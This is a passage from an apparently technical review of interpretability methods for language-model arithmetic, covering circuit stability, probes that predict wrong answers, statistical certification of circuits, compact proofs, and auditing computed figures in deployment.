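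Whether a circuit appears to hold across prompts also depends on whether an auditor compares components or edges. In Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-3-27B, Feldhus and colleagues found that circuits for different rating tasks used largely the same components but overlapped less in their edges. They also found that the most important edges varied between samples of the data, and suggest that larger models have several equivalent routes between the same components. An auditor who compares only edges could therefore mistake a switch between equivalent routes for a change of mechanism.

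### Pruning thresholds and transcoders

*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) prunes one attribution graph at several combinations of node and edge thresholds, then keeps only the edges that survive every pruning.

Parekh combines a strict threshold for nodes with a lenient one for edges, and the reverse, because if each combination were stricter than the one before, the edges that survive all of them would be those in the strictest version. With nine combinations, the average overlap between two pruned graphs was only 0.33 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 in Llama-3.2-1B.

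According to the conference version of *CIRCUS*, the surviving circuit is 28 times smaller than the set of all edges that survive at least once, yet it retains 86% of the full graph's influence. The strongest edges tend to survive pruning, so this result is partly expected. Patching provides more independent evidence. In an earlier version, Parekh copied activations from a prompt with a different answer into the surviving circuit's nodes. This moved the output towards that answer 57% as far as copying them into all the nodes from every pruned graph did. Copying them into the same number of random nodes moved it 20% as far.

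CIRCUS can show which edges depend on the threshold, but it cannot detect errors in the transcoder. If a transcoder skips an intermediate step, the resulting false shortcut may be a strong edge that remains at every threshold.

A second transcoder could expose such an error. The two will have different features, so a researcher must match features by what they do before counting how many they share. Operand plots make this matching possible for two-digit sums. If the explanations from two transcoders still conflict, as they did for the software licence in Gemma-2-2B, the model cannot be the cause, because neither the model nor the prompt has changed.

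### A core that recurs across prompts

Attribution graphs for different prompts may differ in detail but still share a core set of features. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, found this pattern for concepts such as toxicity and truthfulness. They trained a linear probe to detect each concept in the residual stream, then built graphs that explain the probe's score instead of an output token. Across 100 prompts per concept, the features that best predicted the score appeared in the graphs 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature.

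A random feature is a weak baseline because most transcoder features are rarely active. A feature must also recur to some extent to predict well across many prompts. Even then, it may have little to do with the concept. The most informative feature for sentiment appeared in 87 of 100 cases, but it was almost equally active on positive and negative texts. Palit and colleagues think it detects the type of text.

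A feature for "this is a math problem" could appear in the graph of every sum without helping to determine the answer. To find a core that does the arithmetic, a researcher would have to compare these graphs with graphs of prompts that contain numbers but require no addition.

### Another training run

Retraining a model may change how it computes an answer without changing its accuracy, since some small networks have learned modular addition by the clock procedure and others by the pizza procedure.

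To compare attention heads between training runs, researchers first have to match them by behaviour, for example by which tokens each head attends to on the same sums. The heads in a layer have no natural order, so swapping two heads along with their weights leaves the model's output unchanged. The head that brings the first operand to the last position could be head 5 in one run and head 20 in another. If researchers compared heads by number, two models that work identically could appear to have unrelated circuits.

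Fine-tuning starts from existing weights, so components are more likely to stay in the same place. Méloux and colleagues found that circuits in Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version were about equally unstable. This shows that the method is similarly unreliable on both models, but it doesn't show that they share a circuit. If a developer updates a deployed model, an auditor would have to repeat at least the main interventions before applying an old explanation to the new version.

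### Telling noise from a change of mechanism

The most useful first step is to repeat the analysis on new prompts of the same kind. The overlap between the results is the upper limit for any later comparison. If the circuits overlap more as the samples grow, the earlier differences were at least partly noise.

Using more prompts cannot remove real differences between individual prompts. Méloux and colleagues found variation even with exact patching on single pairs of prompts. That method involves no approximation, so the variation comes from the model and the choice of prompts. An edge can matter a lot for one sum and little for another. The average circuit for addition may therefore be stable but still poorly describe how the model computes any particular sum.

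If a change of operands or wording lowers the overlap well below the ceiling, the next step is to test each circuit on the other's prompts. If each works as well there as on its own prompts, the edges that differ are probably interchangeable or unimportant. If the circuits transfer less well than they do between repeated samples, the model probably relies on different components. Sun points out that different sets of components can implement the same algorithm, so the model may still be following the same procedure.

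By this standard, the strongest evidence for a real change comes from the order of long and short operands in Gemma-2-2B, where accuracy changes along with the circuit. The differences that appear when the pruning threshold or scoring method changes come from the analysis, since the model and its inputs stay the same. The two one-way transfers for addition in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are harder to judge. Extracting each circuit again from several new sets of 600 prompts would show whether these transfers persist.

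## Predicting wrong answers from internal signals

An internal signal that separates right answers from wrong ones can help an auditor even if nobody understands the mechanism behind it. To be worth the effort, it also has to find errors that simpler checks, such as recomputing the sum or looking at the model's confidence, miss.

### Sums in digits and in words

De Varda and colleagues tested whether models that correctly complete "forty-four plus twenty-two equals" use the same units as they do for "44 + 22 =". The 2,000 problems each add or subtract two or three numbers of two or three digits, and they came in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. They tested 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The top 1% of MLP units for problems in digits form a model's "numeric circuit", and the researchers found circuits for the other formats in the same way.

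| Format | Median accuracy | Mean overlap with numeric circuit | Correlation of overlap with accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | n/a | n/a |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

An overlap of 0.145 means the two circuits share about a quarter of their units. Two randomly chosen sets of units of the same size would overlap by about 0.005. The correlation of 0.75 is imprecise because, with 13 models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.92. Some of the correlation may come from a third factor, such as model size, that raises both overlap and accuracy.

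To predict whether individual answers were correct, de Varda and colleagues added up the attribution scores of the numeric circuit's units on each problem, a total they call the problem's loading. In English, a higher loading went with correct answers in 12 of the 13 models, but the median correlation was only 0.38, or about 14% of the variance. The medians for Spanish and Italian were 0.32 and 0.29. Real patching gave similar results. The numeric circuit predicted correctness much better than random units did.

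The models were almost always wrong when the loading was low, and they still often failed when it was high, although they were more likely to be right. This makes sense if the circuit only does the arithmetic, because a model that misreads "forty-four" as 40 can add 40 and 22 correctly and still give the wrong answer.

An auditor could therefore reject an answer because its loading is low, but a high loading would not be a reason to accept one. Low loadings are less useful for catching errors in formats where most answers are wrong anyway. For the median model, rejecting every Italian answer, whatever its loading, would be right 93% of the time.

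### Comparison with the model's uncertainty

A much simpler signal is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities just before it answers:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of token i. The entropy is 0 if the model gives one token all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. De Varda and colleagues compared it with circuit loading in Llama-3.1-8B, using a regression that also included the average log-probability of the answer and two trained probes. The table shows how much of the variance in correctness the regression attributes to each signal.

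| Format | Circuit loading | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian | 6.0% | 11.1% |

Entropy did about as well as loading in English and clearly better in the other two languages, though loading still added some information in all three. Loading also matched or exceeded the probes, but the probes were trained to predict correctness on problems written in digits and had to transfer to problems written in words.

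Loading is also harder to obtain because it requires access to the model's activations and, for attribution patching, a second prompt with the plus and minus signs swapped. Anyone who can write that second prompt already knows the expression and could calculate the answer directly. The study is therefore better evidence about why models fail to generalise than for using loading as an error detector.

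### Probes for wrong sums

A probe can predict a wrong answer without a second prompt. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained probes on the residual stream of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B at the equals sign of three-digit sums. The model got 3,329 of 319,972 sums wrong (1.04%). All but one of these errors affected the hundreds digit, so the probes predict only that digit.

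One of their detectors uses the idea of a dial with ten marks. It projects the residual-stream vector x onto two learned directions, w₁ and w₂, and converts the resulting angle into a digit:

θ = atan2(w₁ᵀx, w₂ᵀx), digit = 10θ / 2π

One such probe is trained to predict the digit that the model is about to write, and another to predict the correct digit. The detector flags an error if the two predictions differ. Sun and colleagues compared this detector with four other designs, including a small neural network that predicts directly whether the answer is correct. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, most of the designs were over 90% accurate when applied to the model's late layers.

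A probe can read the correct digit even when the model writes a wrong one. The probe might be doing the addition itself, so Sun and colleagues tested whether it could do so as soon as the operands were available. At layer 5, probes could already read the operands' digits with 88 to 100% accuracy, but probes for the correct sum worked well only in much later layers. Sun and colleagues conclude that the late layers contain partial, noisy information about the correct result, which the model does not always decode.

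The error detectors may also have learned to recognise hard sums rather than the model's failure on a particular one. Wen and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's errors cluster where the carry potential is close to a whole number. If Gemma's errors follow a similar pattern, a detector could score well from a sum's difficulty alone. Testing the detectors on right and wrong answers to equally hard sums would show how much they rely on difficulty. Wen and colleagues' own probe for correctness reached only 82.4% accuracy on balanced data, although a probe of the same type read the model's output digit with 98.8% accuracy. They attribute the difference to the lack of a sharp boundary between right and wrong states.

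The Gemma probes, trained on bare sums, did transfer to word problems. They were about 85% accurate when the model wrote each step as an equation. When it wrote its steps freely, the best probe, trained on sums of three- to five-digit numbers, was 72% accurate.

### Correcting what a probe flags

Sun and colleagues also used a detector to decide when to ask the model to redo a step. Among 685 steps from word problems, the detector flagged 178 errors and 22 correct steps. With the best follow-up message, the model corrected 21 of the 178 errors (11.8%), and all 22 correct steps stayed correct. When Wen and colleagues re-prompted Qwen3-4B on long sums, the model corrected only 0.08% of errors.

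Wen and colleagues had more success by overwriting the digit. One probe reads the last digit of the column total, r, and another estimates the carry potential, Φ. The output digit should then equal

(r + ⌊Φ⌋) mod 10

where ⌊Φ⌋ is Φ rounded down. If the model is about to write a different digit, the method replaces it.

The model wrote 86.3% of digits correctly without help. With no tolerance for errors in the estimate of Φ, the method corrected 44.4% of the wrong digits but made 5.9% of the correct ones wrong. For every 1,000 digits, that is about 61 corrections and 51 new errors, a net gain of only one percentage point in accuracy. Allowing Φ to be off by 0.1 before overwriting a digit raised accuracy to 89.6%. A calculator would get all of these sums right, so the experiment is useful mainly as evidence that the model's activations contain information its output does not use.

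### Asking the model to check its own work

Re-prompting depends on the model being able to tell that a number is wrong. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied this ability in four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. The models read a short worked solution, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", and had to say whether it was valid. The researchers put an error in the equation, the final answer, or both. They counted a pair of prompts as solved only if the model rejected the faulty solution and accepted the correct one, so random guessing would solve 25% of pairs.

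When only the equation was wrong, the models solved between 60.5% and 99.0% of pairs. When the same wrong number appeared in both the equation and the sentence after it, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B fell from 99.0% to 3.4%, and the best model, Phi-3-Mini, solved only 41.0%. But all four models always gave the correct result when they had to complete the equation themselves.

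Bertolazzi and colleagues traced the failure to what they call consistency heads, attention heads mostly in the middle layers that respond to whether the digits in the equation match those in the final answer. They copied the attention patterns of six such heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B from a prompt with one error into a prompt with the same error twice. This made the model much better at rejecting the faulty solution. However, they multiplied the patterns by 3.1, so the experiment is better evidence of what the heads can do than of their influence at normal strength.

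The models may fail to use the correct result because they compute it too late. In most of them, a linear probe could read the result only in the upper layers, after the middle layers had made the comparison. Bertolazzi and colleagues tested this explanation by adding Qwen2.5-1.5B's layer 22 activations, which contain the result, to the residual stream at layer 1. Accuracy on repeated errors rose by around 81 percentage points. Phi-3-Mini also fits the explanation, since it was the only model in which the probe did well in the middle layers.

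The study covers small models and sums of two single-digit numbers, so larger models may check their work better. But it identifies a weakness that an auditor should test for. If a model writes a wrong subtotal and copies it into the total, the model's check of the total may confirm only that the two figures match.

### Attribution graphs of generated code

Attribution graphs might also contain signs of an error. In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this on programs written by the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. They used a set of Python programming tasks, which they also translated into Java and C++. GPT-4o labelled each line of the model's code as right or wrong. For each line, they built an attribution graph and summarised it with measures such as the number of active features, the influence of error nodes and the density of connections. They then trained a classifier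 to predict the label from these measures.

The results are AUROC scores, the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen wrong line as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing gives 50%.

| Language | CodeCircuit | Best baseline | Correct lines flagged when CodeCircuit catches 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 79.9% | 51.4% | 77.8% |
| Java | 68.1% | 57.5% | 79.7% |
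| C++ | 72.2% | 59.1% | 80.5% |

CodeCircuit beats all its baselines, which include entropy, the probability of the most likely token and measures of how activations change between layers. But its classifier learned from labelled examples, while the baselines are fixed formulas, so a classifier trained on simple properties of the code would be a fairer comparison.

One such property is the line's position. GPT-4o was instructed to mark every line after the first violation of the task's requirements as wrong, so later lines are more likely to be labeled wrong. Later lines also follow more text, which tends to produce larger graphs. CodeCircuit may therefore have partly learned how far into the program a line is. This could also explain why its AUROC rose from about 80% to nearly 92% on longer programs.

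The classifiers did not transfer well between languages. A classifier trained on C++ had an AUROC of 53.2% on Python, and the best transfer, from Python to Java, reached 62.2%. He et al. also describe a case in which suppressing one feature made the model write the correct line "high = mid - 1" instead of "high = mid" in a search function. This example is promising, but a few successful cases do not show how often this kind of debugging would work.

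### What a flag is worth

Studies of error detectors often use balanced data, but a deployed model may rarely be wrong. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 2% are wrong. A detector flags 80% of the wrong answers (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the correct answers unflagged (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Correct answers | 98 | 882 | 980 |
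| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 flags, or 14%, point to a real error. If half the answers had been wrong, the same detector would have produced 400 true flags and 50 false ones, and 89% of its flags would have been correct. In general, the share of correct flags is

sensitivity × p / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

where p is the share of answers that are wrong. For half the flags to be correct at an error rate of 2%, the specificity would have to be about 98.4%.

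The detector in the example could still be useful. An auditor who checked the 114 flagged answers would find 16 errors, compared with about two on average in 114 answers chosen at random. But the detector misses four errors, so the auditor could not certify the unflagged answers as correct.

In Sun and colleagues' re-prompting experiment, 89% of the steps the detector flagged were actually wrong, on data in which roughly half of all steps were wrong. If exactly half were, the detector caught about 52% of errors and flagged about 6% of correct steps. Before balancing, about 5.9% of the model's properly formatted steps were wrong. With the same detector, only about a third of flagged steps would be wrong at that error rate, and about one in 13 at the 1.04% error rate for bare sums.

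CodeCircuit has the same problem at the threshold that catches 95% of errors. In the full Python dataset, 18.4% of lines are wrong. Among 1,000 lines from this dataset, the detector would flag about 175 wrong ones and 635 correct ones. An auditor would have to review 81% of the lines, and the flagged lines would be only slightly more likely to be wrong than lines chosen at random.

### When an internal signal adds something

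An auditor who knows the expression can check the model's answer with a calculator, so detectors are only worth considering when the auditor can't easily establish what the model should have calculated.

Asking a model the same question several times can reveal errors without access to its internals. Disagreement between the answers is a warning sign, but a model can also repeat the same wrong answer. If it gives the same wrong total 90% of the time, five independent samples will all agree on that total 59% of the time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls these repeated mistakes self-consistent errors and finds that, unlike other errors, they do not become rarer in larger models. All four types of detector it tested performed poorly on them. Adding information from a second model's hidden states helped, because different models often make different self-consistent errors.

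The model's confidence is even easier to check if the developer provides token probabilities. Entropy was the strongest predictor of wrong answers for sums in words but close to useless for lines of code, so how well this check works depends on the task. The confidence that a model states in words is a separate signal. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) describes earlier research in which activations just after the answer explained part of this stated confidence that token probabilities did not. This suggests that activations contain extra information about how the model rates its answer, but it does not show that the rating is correct.

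An auditor can test whether an internal signal adds anything by comparing how many errors different detectors find in the same number of reviewed answers. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong and there is time to check 100. If the 100 answers with the highest entropy include 12 of the errors, and the top 100 from a ranking that combines entropy with a probe include 14, the probe has added two. The auditor can decide whether finding two more errors is worth the work of training the probe and getting access to the activations. The test needs answers from the deployment, because the error rate and the kinds of error may differ from those in the probe's training data.

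The arithmetic detectors have not yet been tested on the errors an auditor would most need them to catch. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, the expression was known, and an error meant a wrong result for that expression. But a model reading an invoice may correctly add the gross amounts when it should have added the net ones. A probe that compares the model's output with the correct sum of the numbers the model used would find no discrepancy to flag.

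## What it takes to certify a claim about a mechanism

An auditor may want to rely on a claim about the mechanism itself, such as "at most three attention heads carry this answer". Most evidence for such claims is a score on a sample of prompts, with no stated chance that the claim is wrong. A statistical certificate limits the chance of asserting a false claim, and a proof removes it, but researchers have mainly produced proofs for very small networks.

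### Hypothesis tests for circuits

A hypothesis test asks whether chance alone could easily have produced a result. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three common expectations of a circuit into tests. (This is a different group from the one behind the survey of superposition.)

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit should outperform the full model about half the time (between 40 and 60%).
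- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the score of the remaining model should be unrelated to the full model's score.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing a surplus edge that the researchers added at random.

They applied the tests to six known circuits. The two from transformers compiled from known programs passed all three tests. A circuit for continuing repeated text passed independence and minimality, and one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The greater-than circuit and the names circuit in GPT-2 small failed all three. About half the edges in the greater-than circuit were dispensable.

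Failing these tests is more informative than passing them. In the first two, a circuit passes if the test detects no difference, and tests on small samples rarely detect one. With 10 prompts, a circuit that outperforms the model only a quarter of the time would pass a standard equivalence test about three times in four. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real difference.

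The researchers also ran a more lenient test, which compares each circuit with 100 random ones. A circuit must beat at least 96 of them to show, at the 5% level, that it is more faithful than 90% of random circuits. The greater-than and names circuits passed even when the random circuits were 90% as large as the whole model, so they are far from arbitrary. But the effect of removing them was hard to interpret, because replacing activations with values from altered prompts did less damage when done to the entire model than to either circuit alone.

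Standard tests also assume that researchers fix the number of prompts in advance. Researchers who keep adding prompts until they get a favourable result will get one too often. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, avoids this problem with confidence sequences, which are intervals that stay valid however often the researcher checks them, even if the researcher steers the interventions towards suspected failures. On circuits for the names task in GPT-2 small and on networks that read handwritten digits, the confidence sequences certified some high scores and showed that some apparent differences between methods had no statistical support.

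### How evidence adds up to a certificate

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) goes from scoring one given circuit to certifying claims about all circuits up to a certain size. It is a recent preprint from a different group than the one behind CodeCircuit.

They define "carries the answer" using pairs of prompts with different answers. They run the model on one prompt but replace the outputs of a set of heads at the last token with those heads' outputs on the other prompt. The swap succeeds if the model then prefers the other prompt's answer. At a 90% threshold, a set of heads carries the answer if more than 90% of swaps succeed.

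Suppose a set of three heads has a true success rate of 94%, and an auditor who suspects this wants to certify that the rate exceeds 90%. The auditor can start with an evidence score of 1, multiply it by 0.94/0.90 = 1.044 after each success and by 0.06/0.10 = 0.6 after each failure, and assert the claim when the score reaches 20. If the true rate were only 90%, the claim would be false and the average multiplier would be 0.9 × 1.044 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 1, so the score would not grow on average. The probability that it ever reached 20 would then be at most 1/20, or 5%, however long the auditor continued.

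If the true rate is 94%, the logarithm of the score rises per intervention by an average of

D* = 0.94 ln(0.94/0.90) + 0.06 ln(0.06/0.10) ≈ 0.01

It has to rise by ln 20, or about 3, which takes about 300 interventions. He and colleagues prove a general version of this limit:

expected number of interventions ≥ log(1/α) / D*

Here α is the accepted probability of asserting a false claim, and log is the natural logarithm. The information distance D* measures how well an average intervention distinguishes the true mechanism from the most similar one that would make the claim false. The limit applies to any certificate that is sure to assert the claim eventually.

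Close to the threshold, D* shrinks with the square of the gap. If the success rate is 92% instead of 94%, the gap is half as wide and the minimum roughly quadruples, to about 1,200 interventions. He and colleagues tested both gaps on a small recurrent network, with hidden units in place of heads. For the wider gap, the exact minimum was 293 interventions and the median audit took 1,280. For the narrower gap, the minimum was 1,260 and the median was 5,810. Real audits need more interventions than the minimum because the auditor does not know the success rates in advance and has to search among several candidate sets.

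If D* is 0, no amount of data is enough. This happens when a mechanism that makes the claim false would give the same results in every experiment the auditor can run. He and colleagues built two four-unit networks, one recurrent and one feed-forward, that respond identically to every input at a particular delay, so input-output tests at that delay cannot distinguish them. Recording one internal unit distinguished them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

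### Equally accurate models with different circuits

He and colleagues used the names task to compare GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture, which share one training recipe and differ from each other only in their random seed. The table shows how often swaps succeed for each model's best pair and best trio of heads. The last column gives the median effort needed to certify, at a 90% threshold, that three heads are enough in GPT-2 small and two are enough in the others.

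| Model | Task accuracy | Best pair | Best trio | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 93,916 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 528 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 43,756 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 391 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 72,728 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 656 |

GPT-2 small differs substantially from the other five models, because its best pair of heads succeeds less than half the time. At a 95% threshold, the other five also differ in circuit size, with seeds 49 and 343 needing three heads and the rest needing two. This is weak evidence of different mechanisms, because their best pairs succeed between 90.5% and 97.5% of the time, and any threshold within that range will separate them. In seed 21, the circuit size at 95% went from two to three and back during the second half of training, while accuracy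 barely changed.

Without a certificate, researchers usually test every candidate set on the same batch of prompts and check whether the best score exceeds the threshold. This favours sets that scored well by chance. When the best set's true score was half a percentage point below the threshold, this practice still put it above the threshold 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. Certification produced no such errors in 3,600 audits of false claims.

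### Audits of larger models

He and colleagues then audited seven instruction-tuned models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. For each model and task, they searched for promising sets of heads and estimated their success rates in a pilot. Before the first live intervention, they recorded the claims and how many interventions they expected each to need. They certified 220 of the 223 claims they audited, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions per claim. The number of interventions was within the predicted range for 89% of them. The three failures all concerned a 98% threshold in the smallest model. The sets they tested most had success rates of 98.0 to 98.1%, too close to the threshold to certify within the limit of 200,000 interventions.

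He and colleagues certified 220 of the 223 claims they registered, but this rate doesn't measure how often claims about circuits are true, because they registered a claim only if the pilot had already found a set above the threshold. A check on newly drawn prompts is better evidence, since all 220 certified sets exceeded their thresholds, although a 5% error rate per claim would have allowed an average of up to 11 false certificates.

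Showing that no smaller set works takes much more computation, since the auditor has to rule out every smaller set. Ruling out all pairs of heads took between 110,000 and 330,000 interventions. In 6 of the 16 combinations of model and task, the results established the exact circuit size at the 90% threshold. The circuit for recalling capital cities had two heads in the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, but three in the versions with 0.5 and 3 billion.

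The models were tested on names, capitals and multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, but not on arithmetic. The certificates also show only that certain heads are enough to switch the answer. In Llama-3-8B, the heads that bring the operands to the last position might pass the same test. If an auditor replaced these heads' outputs on 27 + 48 with their outputs on 14 + 18, the answer should change from 75 to 32. A certificate would confirm the route the operands take but would not show how the late MLPs add them.

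The method needs only a series of successes and failures, so an auditor could also apply it to MLP neurons or features. For example, the claim could be that swapping a certain group of neurons changes the last digit as predicted in more than 90% of sums. The auditor would need a stricter definition of success than the preprint's, which compares only two possible answers, because a model can prefer 75 to 32 and still answer 85.

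The guarantee also covers only prompts from the same source as the tested ones, and the names task used just 12 sentence templates. Because the preprint is new, other researchers have had little time to check its theorems or repeat the audits.

### From an explanation to a proof

For two-digit sums, an auditor can prove a model's accuracy by running all 10,000 pairs of operands, as Ameisen and colleagues did with Haiku. This requires no explanation of the mechanism. But there are 10²⁰ pairs of numbers with up to ten digits, so a proof for those would need a method that avoids running every pair.

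Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a mechanistic explanation to shorten the proof. They trained 151 one-layer transformers without MLPs to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. These models attend about 3.4 times as strongly to each number as to the next smaller one, and copy what they attend to.

There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Suppose the input is 5, 17, 50, 23. Attention takes a weighted average over the four numbers, so the model must get this input right if it gets right every simpler input made up of 50, 23 and at most one of the other two numbers. Order hardly matters to these models, and the proof can assume the worst order. It then only has to check combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other, of which there are at most 64³, or 262,144.

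An even shorter proof uses the fact that attention depends mainly on a number's size. It treats all numbers well below the largest as one group and assumes the worst member of the group each time.

| Proof | Proven accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | about 140 trillion |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 95.3% | about 34 million |
| Group the smaller numbers | 70.2% | about 2 million |
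| Same, but ignoring that some terms barely vary | 34.9% | about 2 million |

All four rows describe the same models and differ only in how much the proof can guarantee. Gross and colleagues liken their method to an ablation in which every unexplained part takes the value that would hurt accuracy most. Unlike ordinary faithfulness scores, the result therefore doesn't depend on which replacement values a researcher chooses.

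A good explanation shortens the proof because it shows which cases are alike, so the proof can cover them together. If the explanation is inaccurate, the unexplained remainder is larger and the guarantee is weaker. Some of the proofs treat attention as if it depended only on size. With the same kind of proof, Gross and colleagues could prove higher accuracy for models that fit this description more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to assess mechanistic explanations from any source.

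### An MLP as numerical integration

These proofs do not cover MLPs, which perform much of the computation when language models add. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies the MLP in a one-layer network that adds modulo 59 by the pizza procedure. Earlier researchers had found that this MLP doubles an angle, but had confirmed this only by testing every input.

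Yip and colleagues explain how the neurons do this. Each neuron responds to the direction halfway between the operands, shifted by its own angle φᵢ, and its effect on the possible answers is shifted by twice that angle. Apart from a factor that depends on how far apart the operands are, the neurons for one dial together compute

Σᵢ wᵢ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φᵢ)] cos(kc + 2φᵢ) ≈ ∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

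where a and b are the operands, c is a possible answer, k sets the dial's period and wᵢ is the neuron's weight. The integral runs over a full circle, and the result is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron acts like one rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve.

This lets us bound the error without running the model on any sums. Once Yip and colleagues separate out a linear part, the remaining curve has a slope of at most 2. A neuron's rectangle can therefore be off by at most 0.06 at a distance of 0.03 from the point where the neuron samples the curve. Adding up these bounds takes one pass over the neurons, and the total holds for every pair of operands.

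For the network's four dials, the proven upper limits on the relative error were 0.48 to 0.70, which is 11 to 16 times the actual errors of 0.03 to 0.05. The limits are still informative, because assuming that the integral is always zero would give a relative error of 1. They are loose partly because Yip and colleagues had no efficient way to account for neighbouring errors that cancel out. They apply only to the MLP's calculation and do not guarantee the accuracy of the whole model.

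The work also revealed a gap in the pizza account, which predicts weak support for the correct answer when the operands lie opposite each other on a dial. The network's logits fit the clock formula (R² = 0.98) better than the pizza formula (R² = 0.86). Yip and colleagues traced this to a weaker signal in the same neurons, at twice the main frequency, that supports the correct answer when the operands are opposite. The explanation fits some networks better than others. Of 151 networks trained with different seeds, 100 had neurons whose inputs and outputs all matched in frequency.

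### Why large models resist proof

In a larger model, small unexplained errors can add up and make a guarantee useless. Gross and colleagues encountered this problem within a single attention head. When they simplified each of its matrices separately, the individual errors were small, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error.

Suppose each of 32 layers leaves an unexplained error of 5%. If the errors are independent and add up, their total is typically around 28% (√32 × 5%). A proof that cannot rule out the worst case has to allow for 160% (32 × 5%). The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has a reconstruction error of 21.7%, so a proof based on its features would start with a much larger unexplained error. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors do not build up in practice. They suggest that researchers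 may have to settle for guarantees about typical cases.

*Evaluating Explanations* cites later work on compact proofs by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) instead uses neural-network verifiers, programs that check a property over a whole region of inputs. It finds circuits that provably agree with the full model throughout such a region, but its experiments are on vision models. Prompts change by whole tokens rather than by small amounts as pixels can, so a small region around the prompt for one sum may not contain the prompt for any other.

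A proof of accuracy also needs a formal definition of the correct answer, which is easy to give for a + b but often not for an invoice total.

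## Where the number comes from in a deployed system

A customer of a deployed model is unlikely to type "calc: 36+59=". A more typical request is to read a loan statement and say how much interest is due. Suppose the statement gives an outstanding balance of $48,250, an original loan of $50,000, an annual rate of 4.8%, and a 90-day period in a 360-day year. The interest is

48,250 × 0.048 × 90/360 = $579.00

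A model can produce this number in at least four ways, and a circuit or attribution graph covers a different part of the process in each. The model that answers the customer may also differ from the one researchers examined, because companies compress, fine-tune and replace their models.

### Four routes to $579

If the model answers directly, it has to find the balance and the rate, treat 90 days as a quarter of a year, and multiply, all before it writes 579. Evidence from outside arithmetic suggests that models can chain steps internally. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". In the graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". There is also a shortcut from Dallas to "Austin" that skips Texas. When the researchers replaced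 the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

The same kind of swap could show whether a model computes the annual interest, $2,316, as an intermediate step in reaching 579. If it does, replacing the features for 2,316 with those for 2,400 should change the answer to 600. Because the graph treats attention as fixed, it would still not show why the model used the outstanding balance rather than the original loan.

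A larger loan forces many models to write the answer in pieces. On a balance of $48,257,310, the interest is $579,087.72. A model that writes one character at a time needs ten passes for this figure, and each pass has its own graph. The graph for the 7 after the decimal point takes "579,087." as given text, so it cannot show whether those digits were right. The first digit matters most because choosing it depends on the size of the whole number. An error there changes the interest by at least $100,000, while an error in the last digit changes it by a few cents. An average score over all ten graphs would give both errors the same weight.

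A model might also choose later digits before it writes them. Lindsey and colleagues found something similar in rhyming couplets. Haiku often activates features for a possible last word, such as "rabbit", before it starts the line. Suppressing these features changed the ending only when it was done at the line break, where they were active. They found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. If a model plans long numbers in a similar way, a graph built only for the last digit could trace that digit back to an earlier position, but an auditor who inspected only the components active at that digit would miss the plan.

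A model that reasons in writing might first state that 48,250 × 0.048 is 2,316, and then that a quarter of 2,316 is 579. The 2,316 becomes part of the input to later passes, so a graph for the final 579 could be accurate and still explain little more than a division by four. To explain the whole answer, an auditor would need a graph for each number the model writes, including the operands it copies from the statement. The auditor can at least recalculate the written steps easily.

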